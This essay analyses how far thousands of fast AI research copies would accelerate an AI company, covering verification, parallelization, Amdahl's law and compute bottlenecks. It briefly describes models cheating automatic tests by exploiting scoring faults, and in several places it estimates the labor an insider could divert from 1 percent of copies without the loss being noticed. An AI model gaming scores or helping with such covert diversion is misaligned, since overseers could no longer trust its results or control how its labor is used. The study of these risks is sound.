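The formula for the quality factor assumes that an expert checks every result, which is impossible in the running example. The gross labor of 730,000 years amounts to about 440 million three-hour tasks, and the human staff have 900,000 working hours in six months. Even if they did nothing else, each researcher would have to check a result about every seven seconds. Automated tests or other AI copies would have to do almost all of the checking.

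Copies of a model are poor at catching one another's mistakes if they all make the same ones. If three people each misjudge an experiment 20 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, their majority vote is wrong only about 10 percent of the time. Copies that all make the same mistakes are still wrong 20 percent of the time, whether there are three of them or 3,000. The failures in Kirgis and colleagues' study occurred on both questions, and nearly all of them recurred when the team repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Using a rival's model as the checker may therefore help less than a company hopes.

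Copies do vary in some respects. Mitchener and colleagues warn that separate Kosmos runs on the same data may not arrive at the same discoveries. This variation is useful for brainstorming, but its value for checking depends on whether the copies still vary on hard questions.

A model can pass some automatic tests by cheating, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for cheating and corrects the scores of affected runs. A company with millions of results a day could not have people check every suspicious one, so its measured success rate could be well above its real one. But Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating when they read the logs and code from their runs. Their agents tended to give up attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

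### When a copy is worth more than an expert

The quality factor can also be too low, or even exceed 1, in which case it is no longer a share. The agents that METR tests are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they have to look up less. Forethought points out that Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on about 18 trillion tokens, while a person taking in ten tokens a second for 30 years gets through about 10 billion. Such a model knows something about almost every specialty, so a team might not need to find a chemist or a lawyer. On some research tasks with automatic scoring, agents have already beaten human experts, for instance at training small language models more quickly. An estimate based on how long experts take cannot fully count work that the experts could not have done at all.

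Forethought uses a much larger number for future systems, suggesting that superior skill could make an AI workforce ten or more times as productive. It cites a 2012 paper by Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis for a 25-fold difference between the median worker and one three standard deviations above the average. In the running example, a factor of 25 would turn 730,000 gross labor-years into about 18 million expert ones.

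That would be a mistake, because the quality factor compares copies with experts, and the researchers at a leading AI company are already far better than the median worker. Part of the 25-fold difference is therefore already in the baseline. Some of the difference may also come from speed, which the running example has already counted by multiplying by ten. Differences in output may also reflect better equipment, assistants and assignments, which a copy does not acquire by being skilled.

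Exceptional skill could be worth more than any multiple of ordinary labor, because 25 average researchers may never have the idea that one brilliant researcher has. But a company would need evidence that its model has such ideas. The rejected papers and unusable evaluations are evidence that the models tested so far do not.

### The running example

The example uses a quality factor of 0.1. Like its other inputs, the number is illustrative. It is about a third of the 0.29 calculated for three-hour tasks, on the reasoning that six months of research includes longer and vaguer work. The company then has

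730,000 × 0.1 = 73,000 expert labor-years,

which is 146 times the 500 labor-years of its human staff. The last column of the table shows what an insider would get by diverting 1 percent of the copies.

| Quality factor | Expert labor-years | Compared with the human staff's 500 | From 1 percent of the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7,300 | 15 times | 73 |
| 0.1 | 73,000 | 146 times | 730 |
| 1 | 730,000 | 1,460 times | 7,300 |

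A factor of 0.01 might suit original research with little human guidance, while a factor of 1 requires every hour of a copy's work to be as good as an expert's. If the copies finish their work at ten times human speed, even the lowest factor leaves far more labor than the human staff provide. But if they needed as many tokens as GPT-5 at its least efficient, the gross total would be 22,000 labor-years, and a factor of 0.01 would reduce that to 220, less than half of what the 1,000 researchers do themselves.

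## Discount for work that cannot be divided

In six months, the copies in the running example do 73,000 expert labor-years of work, 146 times as much as the human staff. Research will not go 146 times as fast, because people and years are only partly interchangeable. A hundred people working for a year and one person working for a hundred years both put in 100 labor-years. If the job is to proofread unrelated pages, they get about the same amount done. But if each answer determines the next question, the one person gets through a hundred years' worth of questions, while the hundred people get through only about a year's worth because most of them spend the year waiting for someone else's answer.

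Fred Brooks made this argument about software in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), after managing the development of the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers. Managers planned projects in man-months, as if a job that took one person a year would take twelve people a month. Brooks objected that this works only when people can share a task without talking to one another. His best-known counterexample is pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women are assigned to it. On a software project, experienced staff also have to stop work to train newcomers, and more people have to coordinate. A team of n people has n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs who may need to keep each other informed, which is 45 pairs for 10 people and about 500,000 for 1,000. Brooks concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

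AI copies avoid some of these problems. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, notes that new copies can start with the same information and share code and experiment logs, without years of education. He thinks switching from human to machine researchers could cause a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together. But 30,000 copies form about 450 million pairs, so a company would have to divide them into teams, as it does with people, and each team would make decisions without knowing most of what the others had found.

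### Tasks that stay at human speed

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl considered how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. Let u be the share of the original time that stays as slow as before, and S the factor by which the rest speeds up. Then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (u + (1 − u) ÷ S)

If a tenth of the work stays at its old speed, the whole speeds up at most tenfold, even if the other nine tenths take no time at all. With S = 146, the speedup is already 9.4 times, so more copies would gain the company almost nothing. The speedup is smaller when AI can do less of the work. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) applies Amdahl's law to science and calculates that doing 40 percent of the work 90 times as fast makes the whole only about 1.65 times as fast.

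The slow part of an AI company's work might be judging which ideas are worth pursuing, a task the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did badly. Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same mix of tasks as before, but a company short of good judgment could change the mix by having its AI copies test a hundred mediocre ideas instead of asking a person to pick the best one.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds this possibility into a model of AI research. Some tasks are open to AI and the rest only humans can do, so the human researchers all move to the human-only tasks. If those are a tenth of the total, each gets ten times as much human labor as before. How much research this allows depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, ε, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. With unlimited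 AI labor, the ceiling is

research effort ÷ effort of the human staff alone = (1 ÷ u)^(1 ÷ (1 − ε))

where u is the human-only share. If ε is 0, research needs its tasks in fixed proportions and the ceiling is 10, as in Amdahl's law. At Tadepalli's main value, 0.61, the ceiling is about 366. The running example has only 146 times the human labor, so it cannot reach that. Putting 146 into Tadepalli's full formula gives these multiples of the human staff's research effort:

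| Share of tasks only humans can do | Fixed proportions (ε = 0) | ε = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 2 | 5.6 |
| One tenth | 10 | 87 |
| One hundredth | 100 | 147 |

If humans have to do a tenth of the tasks, the company wastes between 40 and 93 percent of its labor, depending on ε. Nobody has measured ε for AI research. Tadepalli takes a value of 0.61 from an economic model by Epoch AI and allows for values from 0 to 0.83.

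The human-only share should also shrink as models improve. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the task horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human-only work, so one doubling would reduce a 10 percent share to 4 percent. This estimate assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. Judgment doesn't fit that assumption well, because an experienced researcher may need only a minute to see that an idea is hopeless, while a model with a horizon of many hours may still miss it.

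The model also shows a weakness in the quality factor. Standard growth models add researchers together as if they differed only in productivity. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of computer-science freshmen could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The running example does the same kind of addition when it treats 30,000 copies with a quality factor of 0.1 as equal to 3,000 experts. This is reasonable if the copies fail at random on nine tasks out of ten, but not if they always fail at the same nine.

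### The cost of duplication

Even copies that can do every task will sometimes do the same one. In manufacturing, two identical teams make twice as many cars. In research, two teams that write the same paper have produced one paper's worth of knowledge. Economists call this stepping on toes, and they describe it with a parallel exponent, λ:

pace of research = (number of workers)^λ

With λ = 1, doubling the workers doubles the pace. With λ = 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many workers, and increasing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many.

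Published values of λ vary widely. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives 1.40, averaging estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three fields of AI. Taken literally, this means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating each other's work, and Tadepalli's model does not allow λ to exceed 1. The number is probably high partly because computing power was growing in the same years. Chan and colleagues warn that, with such data, gains that came from the chips can be mistaken for gains from research labor. They also note that Ho and Whitfill measured research labor by counting people who had published papers in a field, which is a crude measure.

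Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, use much lower values: 0.7 for an AI company that grows from 800 to 4,000 researchers and 0.3 for one that grows from 4,000 to 200,000. These are judgments, not measurements, but Brooks's argument gives reason to expect λ to fall as the workforce grows. Tadepalli thinks the historical growth rates cannot determine λ, because they reveal only ratios between λ and other unknowns. The running example uses λ = 0.5, which is illustrative, like its other inputs.

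### Ideas that get harder to find

One of those unknowns is how quickly the remaining problems get harder. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each step tends to need more work than the last. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers it has doubled its efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that needs 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If the second doubling needs only three papers, it takes 1.5 months, and progress speeds up.

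Economists combine λ with β, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find, in the ratio r = λ ÷ β. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Forethought collects central estimates of r from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, and Tadepalli's estimate for AI research is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. None of these figures can be used in place of λ, because the same r can result from different values of λ. An r of 1.4 could come from λ = 1.4 and β = 1, or from λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, and a sudden increase in workers would have very different effects in the two cases.

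The progress multiplier needs no separate discount for β, because the human staff alone would have had to solve the same problems in the same order, and harder problems would have slowed them by the same factor. But β does affect how much better the company's AI is after a given number of progress-years, and whether the improved copies then speed up the work further. The running example leaves out that feedback and assumes the copies stay the same for six months.

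### Very large workforces

All of these formulas are based on workforces that grew gradually. Chan and colleagues warn that such models may fail for extremely large amounts of research labor. Economists have checked them against growth of a few percent a year, but in the limit they predict that infinite labor brings infinite progress in finite time. This is impossible because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware has a maximum speed. Chan and colleagues note that the number of American researchers took seven decades to grow 100-fold. The company in the running example gets 146 times its old labor as soon as it switches on its copies.

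Trammell argues that adding workers can't speed up research without limit, as the usual formula implies. Under that formula, some number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, which is impossible because someone has to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times. Trammell proposes that research depends on whichever is smaller, the labor available or the amount of labor that current tools can divide and coordinate. Once a company reaches that second limit, more copies of its AI add nothing until it develops better tools, such as a simulator that lets many teams test changes at once.

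Nobody knows where the limit is for AI research. Trammell says that the question has barely been studied, and suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time to see at what size extra agents stop helping. He also thinks that present copies are too similar to one another. A hundred copies of Einstein, for example, might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

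### Faster copies escape the penalty

The exponent λ applies to the number of people working at the same time, not to how fast each one works. A researcher who works twice as fast doesn't have to keep an extra colleague informed or risk duplicating his work, and she still knows the result of each step before she starts the next. If everyone on a staff works twice as fast, the staff completes twice as many steps in a month.

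So the 146-fold labor in the running example has to be separated into speed and number. Each copy works at ten times human speed for 8,760 hours a year instead of 1,800, which makes its serial gain

10 × 8,760 ÷ 1,800 = 48.7.

There are 30 copies for each human researcher, and with a quality factor of 0.1 they count as three experts. The two gains multiply to 146, but only the second is subject to λ. Treating all the labor as extra workers gives

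146^0.5 = 12,

while separating the two gives

48.7 × 3^0.5 = 84.

Both calculations use the same labor and the same λ, but they differ by a factor of seven. Applying λ to a total in labor-years assumes that the copies work at human speed and that there are 146,000 good ones instead of 3,000.

The higher figure depends on two assumptions. The first is that a copy can work on the same problem day and night. If it has to hand over to a new session every few hours, it must pass on its progress in notes, and some information will be lost. The second is that lower quality has the same effect as having fewer copies. That makes sense if a tenth of the copies' results are good and someone can pick them out. But if each copy has to attempt every step ten times before getting it right, the chain of steps moves ten times more slowly, and the calculation becomes 4.87 × 30^0.5 = 27.

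Gains in serial speed can justify running chips inefficiently. On the invented rack of chips described earlier, running 60 fast agents instead of 1,000 slow ones cut total output by nearly half. But with λ = 0.5, 60 agents at nine times the speed give a pace of 9 × 60^0.5 = 70, against 1,000^0.5 = 32 for the slow ones. A company that wants the most research rather than the most text should choose the fast setting. This holds only for work that consists of thinking, because faster agents don't speed up the experiments or deliveries they wait for.

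### Experiments with teams of agents

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested when dividing work among AI agents helps. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using models from three companies and six sets of tasks, for a total of 260 combinations. In one kind of team the agents worked independently, in another they reported to a coordinator, in a third they talked to one another directly, and in the fourth they had a coordinator and also talked directly. Each team got the same tools, instructions and total computation as the single agent.

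The results depended mostly on the task. On financial analysis, which agents can split into separate questions, a team with a coordinator did 80.8 percent better than one agent. On web browsing, the best teams did 9.2 percent better. On a planning game, where each move limits the next, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than the single agent. Kim and colleagues explain that team members had to compress what they knew into short messages, and that sharing the computation left each of them with too little for the whole plan. Teams also amplified errors, 17-fold when agents worked independently and about fourfold when a coordinator checked their work.

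For sequential tasks, λ is close to zero rather than negative, despite the 70 percent loss. The team and the single agent had the same amount of computation, so the experiment measures the effect of dividing a fixed amount of labor. A company with spare copies can always give a sequential task to one of them and leave the others out, so the extra copies add nothing but do no harm. Kim and colleagues' statistical model explains only about 37 percent of the variation in performance, so it is a better guide to which tasks to divide than to how much a company would gain.

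*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications together used the fewest tokens per agent in teams of about eight. In larger teams, coordination took up a growing share of the work. This result only covers token use, and a team of 20 could still finish sooner than a team of eight. But it suggests that 30,000 copies would do better as several thousand small teams than as one large team, provided the company has several thousand separate problems for them.

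The rewriting of Bun shows how well division can work on a suitable project. Bun is a program for running JavaScript software, with over 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using an early version of Claude Fable 5 to translate its 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The work took 11 days and about 50 workflows, each a loop in which some copies of the model wrote or repaired code while others, which saw only the changes, looked for reasons it was wrong. Sumner estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a full year, 33 times as long.

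The copies began interfering with one another's work about two minutes after the main translation started. One copy set aside unfinished changes in the shared files, another restored them, and soon the files were reset altogether. Sumner banned the commands responsible and divided the work among four separate folders, with 16 copies in each. If all 64 had run for the full 11 days, they would have put in about nine labor-years. That is probably more than the small team would have put in, so the copies saved calendar time rather than labor.

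Few large projects are as easy to divide as Bun's Rust rewrite. The program already existed, so nobody had to decide what to build, and its 1,448 files could be divided among the copies. Bun also had a test suite with a million checks that worked in either language. But more copies would not have sped the project up much. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the parallel writing took about two days. If unlimited copies had done that part instantly, the other nine days of repairs and testing would have remained, and the project would have gone only 1.2 times as fast.

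Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and his estimate of a year is a guess about a hypothetical team. But the resulting code was usable. Willison (2026) found traces of it in Anthropic's coding tool and concluded that it was running on millions of devices.

### Would a slower company be much worse?

No experiment has yet tested a whole AI company with thousands of fast copies. Greenblatt and Lifland approach the question from the other direction, by asking how much a company would lose if its staff were slower. They imagine three companies with the same total amount of computing:

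| | Researchers | Quality | Time to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 800 | Median of today's leading companies | 1 week |
| NormalCorp | 4,000 | Today's mix | 1 year |
| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | World's best | 50 years |

SlowCorp would surely achieve much less than NormalCorp, and Greenblatt and Lifland think NormalCorp could match its results in a tenth of the time or less. AutomatedCorp, which represents a company with 200,000 AI copies running at 50 times human speed, has the same advantages over NormalCorp that NormalCorp has over SlowCorp, with an even larger increase in staff. It should therefore also be at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland's best guess is that its algorithms would improve about 20 times as fast. Anyone who expects little gain from faster researchers has to explain why slower ones would reduce progress so much.

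One possible explanation is that companies already balance people against computers. A wheat farmer with enough water for his land would lose most of his crop if the water ran out, but would gain little from a hundred times as much. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much, because the computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and has remained useful. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and wonder whether human speed would help them. The aliens could wrongly argue that they had already reached diminishing returns.

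A better objection appears in the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. SlowCorp has 625,000 advanced chips for every researcher and only a week to use them, which is less time than a normal training run takes. Today's methods would be useless to it because they were developed for companies with far more staff per chip. A company that had always worked under SlowCorp's limits would have found other methods and would do better. Another commenter spreads the same few hours of work over 50 years, with a normal number of chips, and expects this version of SlowCorp to get a lot more done. Part of SlowCorp's failure therefore comes from the hurry and the mismatch between staff and chips. NormalCorp never had those problems, so AutomatedCorp gains no advantage over it by avoiding them.

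The thought experiment is more useful for challenging confident skeptics than for producing a number. The guess of 20 is lower than the other assumptions imply. AutomatedCorp's serial gain of 50, which already includes nights and weekends, is close to the 48.7 of the running example. Multiplying it by 50^0.3 for the larger staff gives about 160. Greenblatt and Lifland must therefore be applying an eightfold discount for something other than duplication, and the most obvious candidate is the fixed supply of computers for experiments. AI researchers interviewed by Forethought for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* put the overall acceleration from abundant AI labor at 2 to 20 times, but stressed their uncertainty. Greenblatt and Lifland's guess is at the top of that range.

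### The running example

Separating speed from number makes the result much less sensitive to λ, which is fortunate because nobody knows what λ is.

| λ | All 146-fold labor treated as extra workers | 48.7-fold speed and 3-fold number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.5 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 84 |
| 0.7 | 33 | 105 |
| 1 | 146 | 146 |

With a multiplier of 84, six months contain 42 progress-years, before any discount for experiments or outside delays. A progress-year is a year of work by a staff that stays at 1,000 people. Real AI companies have been growing, and Tadepalli cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff increased about 2.3-fold a year. If labor were all that mattered, a 1,000-person company that kept hiring at that rate would make the same progress in about seven years. It would then employ some 360,000 researchers, so the comparison cannot be extended much further. With the lower multiplier of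 12, six months contain six progress-years, which would take a company growing that fast about three years.

Duplication also means that an insider with 1 percent of the copies, and so 1 percent of the labor, gets more than 1 percent of the research pace. With λ = 0.5, those copies work at a tenth of the full pace, which is still 8.4 times the pace of the entire human staff. The company keeps 99.5 percent of its pace, so nobody would notice the loss by watching how fast research advances. At λ = 0.7, the insider's pace falls to 4.2 times that of the human staff.

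All these multipliers assume that the copies can do every step. If a tenth of the steps have to wait for a person working at human speed, Amdahl's law reduces the multiplier from 84 to 9. If only one step in a hundred has to wait, the multiplier is 46.

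## Discount for experiments and the computers they need

The copies in the running example would do research 84 times as fast as the human staff if research consisted only of thinking, but much of AI research is testing. Nobody can work out on paper how well a new way of training a language model will perform, because the result depends on how billions of numbers inside the model adjust to the data. To find out whether a different mix of text would help, a researcher has to train one model on the new mix and another on the old one, then compare them. Changes to a model's structure, or to the procedure that adjusts its numbers, need the same kind of test, and every test occupies some of the company's chips until it ends.

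The need for tests limits research through latency, the time a single test takes, and quantity, the number of tests the company's chips can run in a given period. Even a company with plenty of chips has to wait for a month-long run to end. Tests that take only an hour may still be delayed if thousands of them are waiting for chips.

### How long a run takes

The longest runs are the ones that produce a new frontier model. Epoch AI reports that their length has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It can't grow forever, because algorithms and chips improve while a run is under way, and a company that starts later with better ones can overtake a company that started earlier. Epoch estimates that the efficiency of algorithms triples every year and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing. The best length for a run is then 1 divided by the combined growth rate:

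1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.72 years, or 8.6 months,

which agrees with Epoch's central estimate. By the same formula, a company whose algorithms improved five times as fast would want runs of no more than about two months. Faster research therefore makes shorter runs worthwhile, but the company still has to wait for them. If a new training run takes three months, a round figure that Epoch AI uses for illustration, only two fit one after the other into a six-month lead, however many copies the company has.

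Smaller tests finish sooner, but the wait for their results still matters because the multiplier of 84 comes mostly from serial speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher spends four weeks designing and coding each test, which then runs for two weeks. Copies with a serial gain of 48.7 do the four weeks of work in about 14 hours. The cycle shrinks from six weeks to just over two, so research goes 2.9 times as fast. If the test ran for only one day, research would go 18 times as fast.

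A company can get results sooner by spreading a test over more chips or by running tests at the same time. Running tests at the same time takes much more computing when each result determines what to test next. Suppose a project needs ten tests in a row, and each can succeed or fail. To get all ten results at once, the company has to run every test that might be needed, which is 1 + 2 + 4 and so on up to 512, or 1,023 tests in total. This takes a tenth of the time and about a hundred times as much computing.

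### How many runs fit

AI companies already use most of their research computing to find out what works. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that the final training runs of its released models accounted for 9.6 percent of it. The share was 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest of each company's spending went to experiments, generating training data and models that were never released.

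These are shares of spending, and Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs. Chips stand idle between runs, jobs fail, and researchers stop to look for bugs. Copies that watch every run day and night could recover some of this time.

The copies also need chips to run on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have been 1 percent or less at the start. A chip that runs an AI worker isn't running an experiment, so a company has to decide how many experiments to give up to run its AI workers.

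Companies are also buying more chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. These purchases speed up research, but the progress multiplier excludes their effect. The running example therefore sets experiment compute at 1, the amount the human staff would have had without AI.

### How well labor replaces experiments

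Economists have a standard formula for output that depends on two inputs, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research:

Y = [αC^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Y is the pace of research, C is experiment compute and L is research labor, each expressed as a multiple of its level with the human staff alone. The weight α is the importance of compute relative to labor. The formula raises each input to the power ρ, takes a weighted average, and then raises the result to the power 1/ρ.

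The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labor can replace experiment compute. If σ is near 0, the scarcer input limits the pace, just as a company with one truck gains nothing by hiring a second driver for the same shift. If σ is 1, the formula becomes C^α × L^(1 − α), and adding labor always raises the pace, but by less and less. If σ is below 1, the pace has a ceiling however much labor is added. When C is 1, that ceiling is α^(1/ρ).

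Suppose that the two inputs matter equally, so α is 0.5. With L = 84 and σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, and

Y = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 84) = 2.0.

The table gives the results for other values of σ.

| σ | Progress multiplier | Progress-years in six months | Ceiling with unlimited labor | Multiplier if α = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 16 | 2.7 |
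| 1 | 9.2 | 4.6 | None | 4.4 |
| 2 | 26 | 13 | None | 14 |

Without this discount, the six months would contain 42 progress-years. The discount removes two thirds of them even if labor easily replaces experiments. At σ = 0.5, the company's 73,000 expert labor-years produce one progress-year.

The last column shows that α matters as well. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, α should be about equal to the share it spends on computing. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on computing for research and development and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. Even if the remaining $2.9 billion had all paid for research staff, computing would have been 59 percent of research costs. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill use a share of about two thirds and calculate that accounting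 for compute this way cuts the returns to research effort to about a third. An α of 0.5 is therefore somewhat generous to the copies.

The table also assumes that the copies take no chips away from experiments. If they take a fifth of those chips, C falls to 0.8, and the multiplier at σ = 1 falls from 9.2 to 8.2. With σ near 0, the multiplier falls from 1 to 0.8, so the company would do research more slowly than before it had any AI workers. The formula includes only the quantity of experiments, not the time spent waiting for slow runs, which could reduce all these multipliers further.

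### One set of data, two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. During those years, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If computers can easily replace researchers, a company should respond by buying far more computing for each researcher. If it needs the two in fixed proportions, the ratio should hardly change. The size of the response gives σ:

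ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They took staff numbers from the data firm PitchBook, wages from financial statements, job advertisements and similar sources, and compute prices from the cost of renting chips. They estimated σ at 2.58, which means that when the price of computing halved relative to wages, companies used six times as much of it per employee.

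This calculation treats a unit of computing as equally useful in 2014 and 2024. But models have grown enormously, and a test that was large enough to be informative in 2014 may reveal little about a model of 2024. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, in which the input is the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models. They obtained this number by dividing a company's research compute by the compute of its training runs. Training runs grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. If a company spends more on something even as it becomes more expensive, it probably has no good substitute. The second estimate of σ was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0. (A value below 0 is impossible in the model.)

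In the running example, the first estimate gives a multiplier of 30 and the second a multiplier of 1. From the same data, the six-month lead could therefore contain 15 progress-years or only half a progress-year.

Neither estimate is well supported. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Denain and Wu's figures imply that OpenAI's other research computing in 2024 cost about nine times as much as its final training runs. This kind of error would not affect σ if it were the same every year, but nobody knows whether it was.

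The first estimate is sensitive to how one measures the price of computing. When Whitfill and Wu calculated that price differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would give the running example a multiplier of 6.9. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### Getting more from each experiment

Some skeptics rely on estimates from other industries. Epoch AI noted that σ is about 0.7 in American manufacturing, and the same value would limit AI research to about six times its present pace. Tom Davidson replied in a Forethought paper first published in April 2025. He reports that economic estimates imply ceilings between 2 and 100 times the present pace, but he considers a ceiling below 10 implausible for AI and gives several reasons to expect a higher σ than in manufacturing.

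One reason, which resembles Chan and colleagues' warning about very large workforces, is that economists' estimates come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital often varies only about twofold. Under the formula, doubling labor speeds up research 1.33 times if σ is 0.5, 1.41 times if it is 1, and 1.46 times if it is 2. Measurement errors could easily hide differences that small. With 84 times the labor, the speedups for the same values of σ are 2, 9.2 and 26 times.

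Davidson also objects that these studies measure the effect of more workers, while AI workers would be faster and perhaps smarter too. He cites a hypothesis by the economist Charles Jones that firms need time to find production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Factories may take years to reorganize, but fast AI workers might reorganize in days or weeks.

He also argues that research needs experiments rather than computing as such, and that the copies can run more experiments on the same chips. They can test ideas on smaller models, choose more informative tests, and stop a test as soon as its outcome is clear. They can also write more efficient code. If they make training twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research because a washing-machine factory has no equivalent of a smaller experiment.

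If the copies double the number of useful experiments, so that C is 2 instead of 1, the multiplier rises from 9.2 to 13 at σ = 1, but from 2.0 to 3.9 at σ = 0.5. When labor is a poor substitute for experiments, almost all of the gain from having more researchers must come from making experiments better or making them need less computing. A company in that position should have its copies make its experiments more efficient before asking them for new ideas.

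Davidson lists his reasons roughly from least to most important. The last is that some ways of improving AI, perhaps including better software around a model, may not need large experiments. A shortage of computing power would hold back progress only if it blocked every approach, and a company would switch to whichever approach made the best use of abundant labor.

His best guess is that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, which is equivalent to σ between 0.83 and 1. With α at 0.5, the multiplier in the running example is then between 5.7 and 9.2. He expects a shortage of compute to matter much more once labor has grown about 100,000-fold, because the ceilings for different values of ρ are far apart by then.

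The main objection to relying on smaller experiments is that their results may not carry over to large models. A researcher whom Forethought interviewed gave the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. The method works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a company that tested it only on small models might have abandoned one of the most useful techniques in the field. The copies could run thousands of small tests and still need someone to pay for a large one to learn which results carry over.

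Davidson replies that if large experiments were essential, progress should already have slowed. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so the number of experiments near the size of the largest models has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is a good argument if the improvements didn't depend on larger models. But Cunningham and colleagues cite *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI*, in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some of the past decade's new algorithms seem to have been better mainly because companies had more computing to use them with.

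Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme model, in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves capability at 100 until the company gets more computers. They also suggest a more hopeful explanation, that companies found algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling up. A company with fast researchers and a fixed number of chips would look for different algorithms and might find them.

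### Five researchers' guesses

In the March 2024 interviews, Forethought asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 copies of each colleague worked at 30 times human speed. The computing power available for experiments would keep growing as before, and the copies would run on separate chips. The researchers estimated how much faster they would have finished one of their past projects, and how much faster AI would advance overall. The table converts their answers into multiples of the normal pace.

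| Researcher | Past project | AI progress overall | Gain in experiment speed from smaller tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 over the next 3 years' worth of progress, 2 to 2.5 over 10 | 5 percent |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 over 5 years' worth | More than from removing all bugs (1.5 to 2 times) |
| 3 | 8 to 11, possibly far more | 20 over 60 years' worth | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 | 10 over 3 years' worth, 2.5 to 3.3 over 10 | "Massively speeds things up" |
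| 5 | No estimate | 3 over 3 years' worth, 5 to 10 over 10 | 15 to 20 percent |

The researchers expected 900 times the labor to make progress 1.5 to 20 times as fast. Most of them thought the main obstacle was how long experiments take to run. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips, so more researchers would mostly lengthen the queue.

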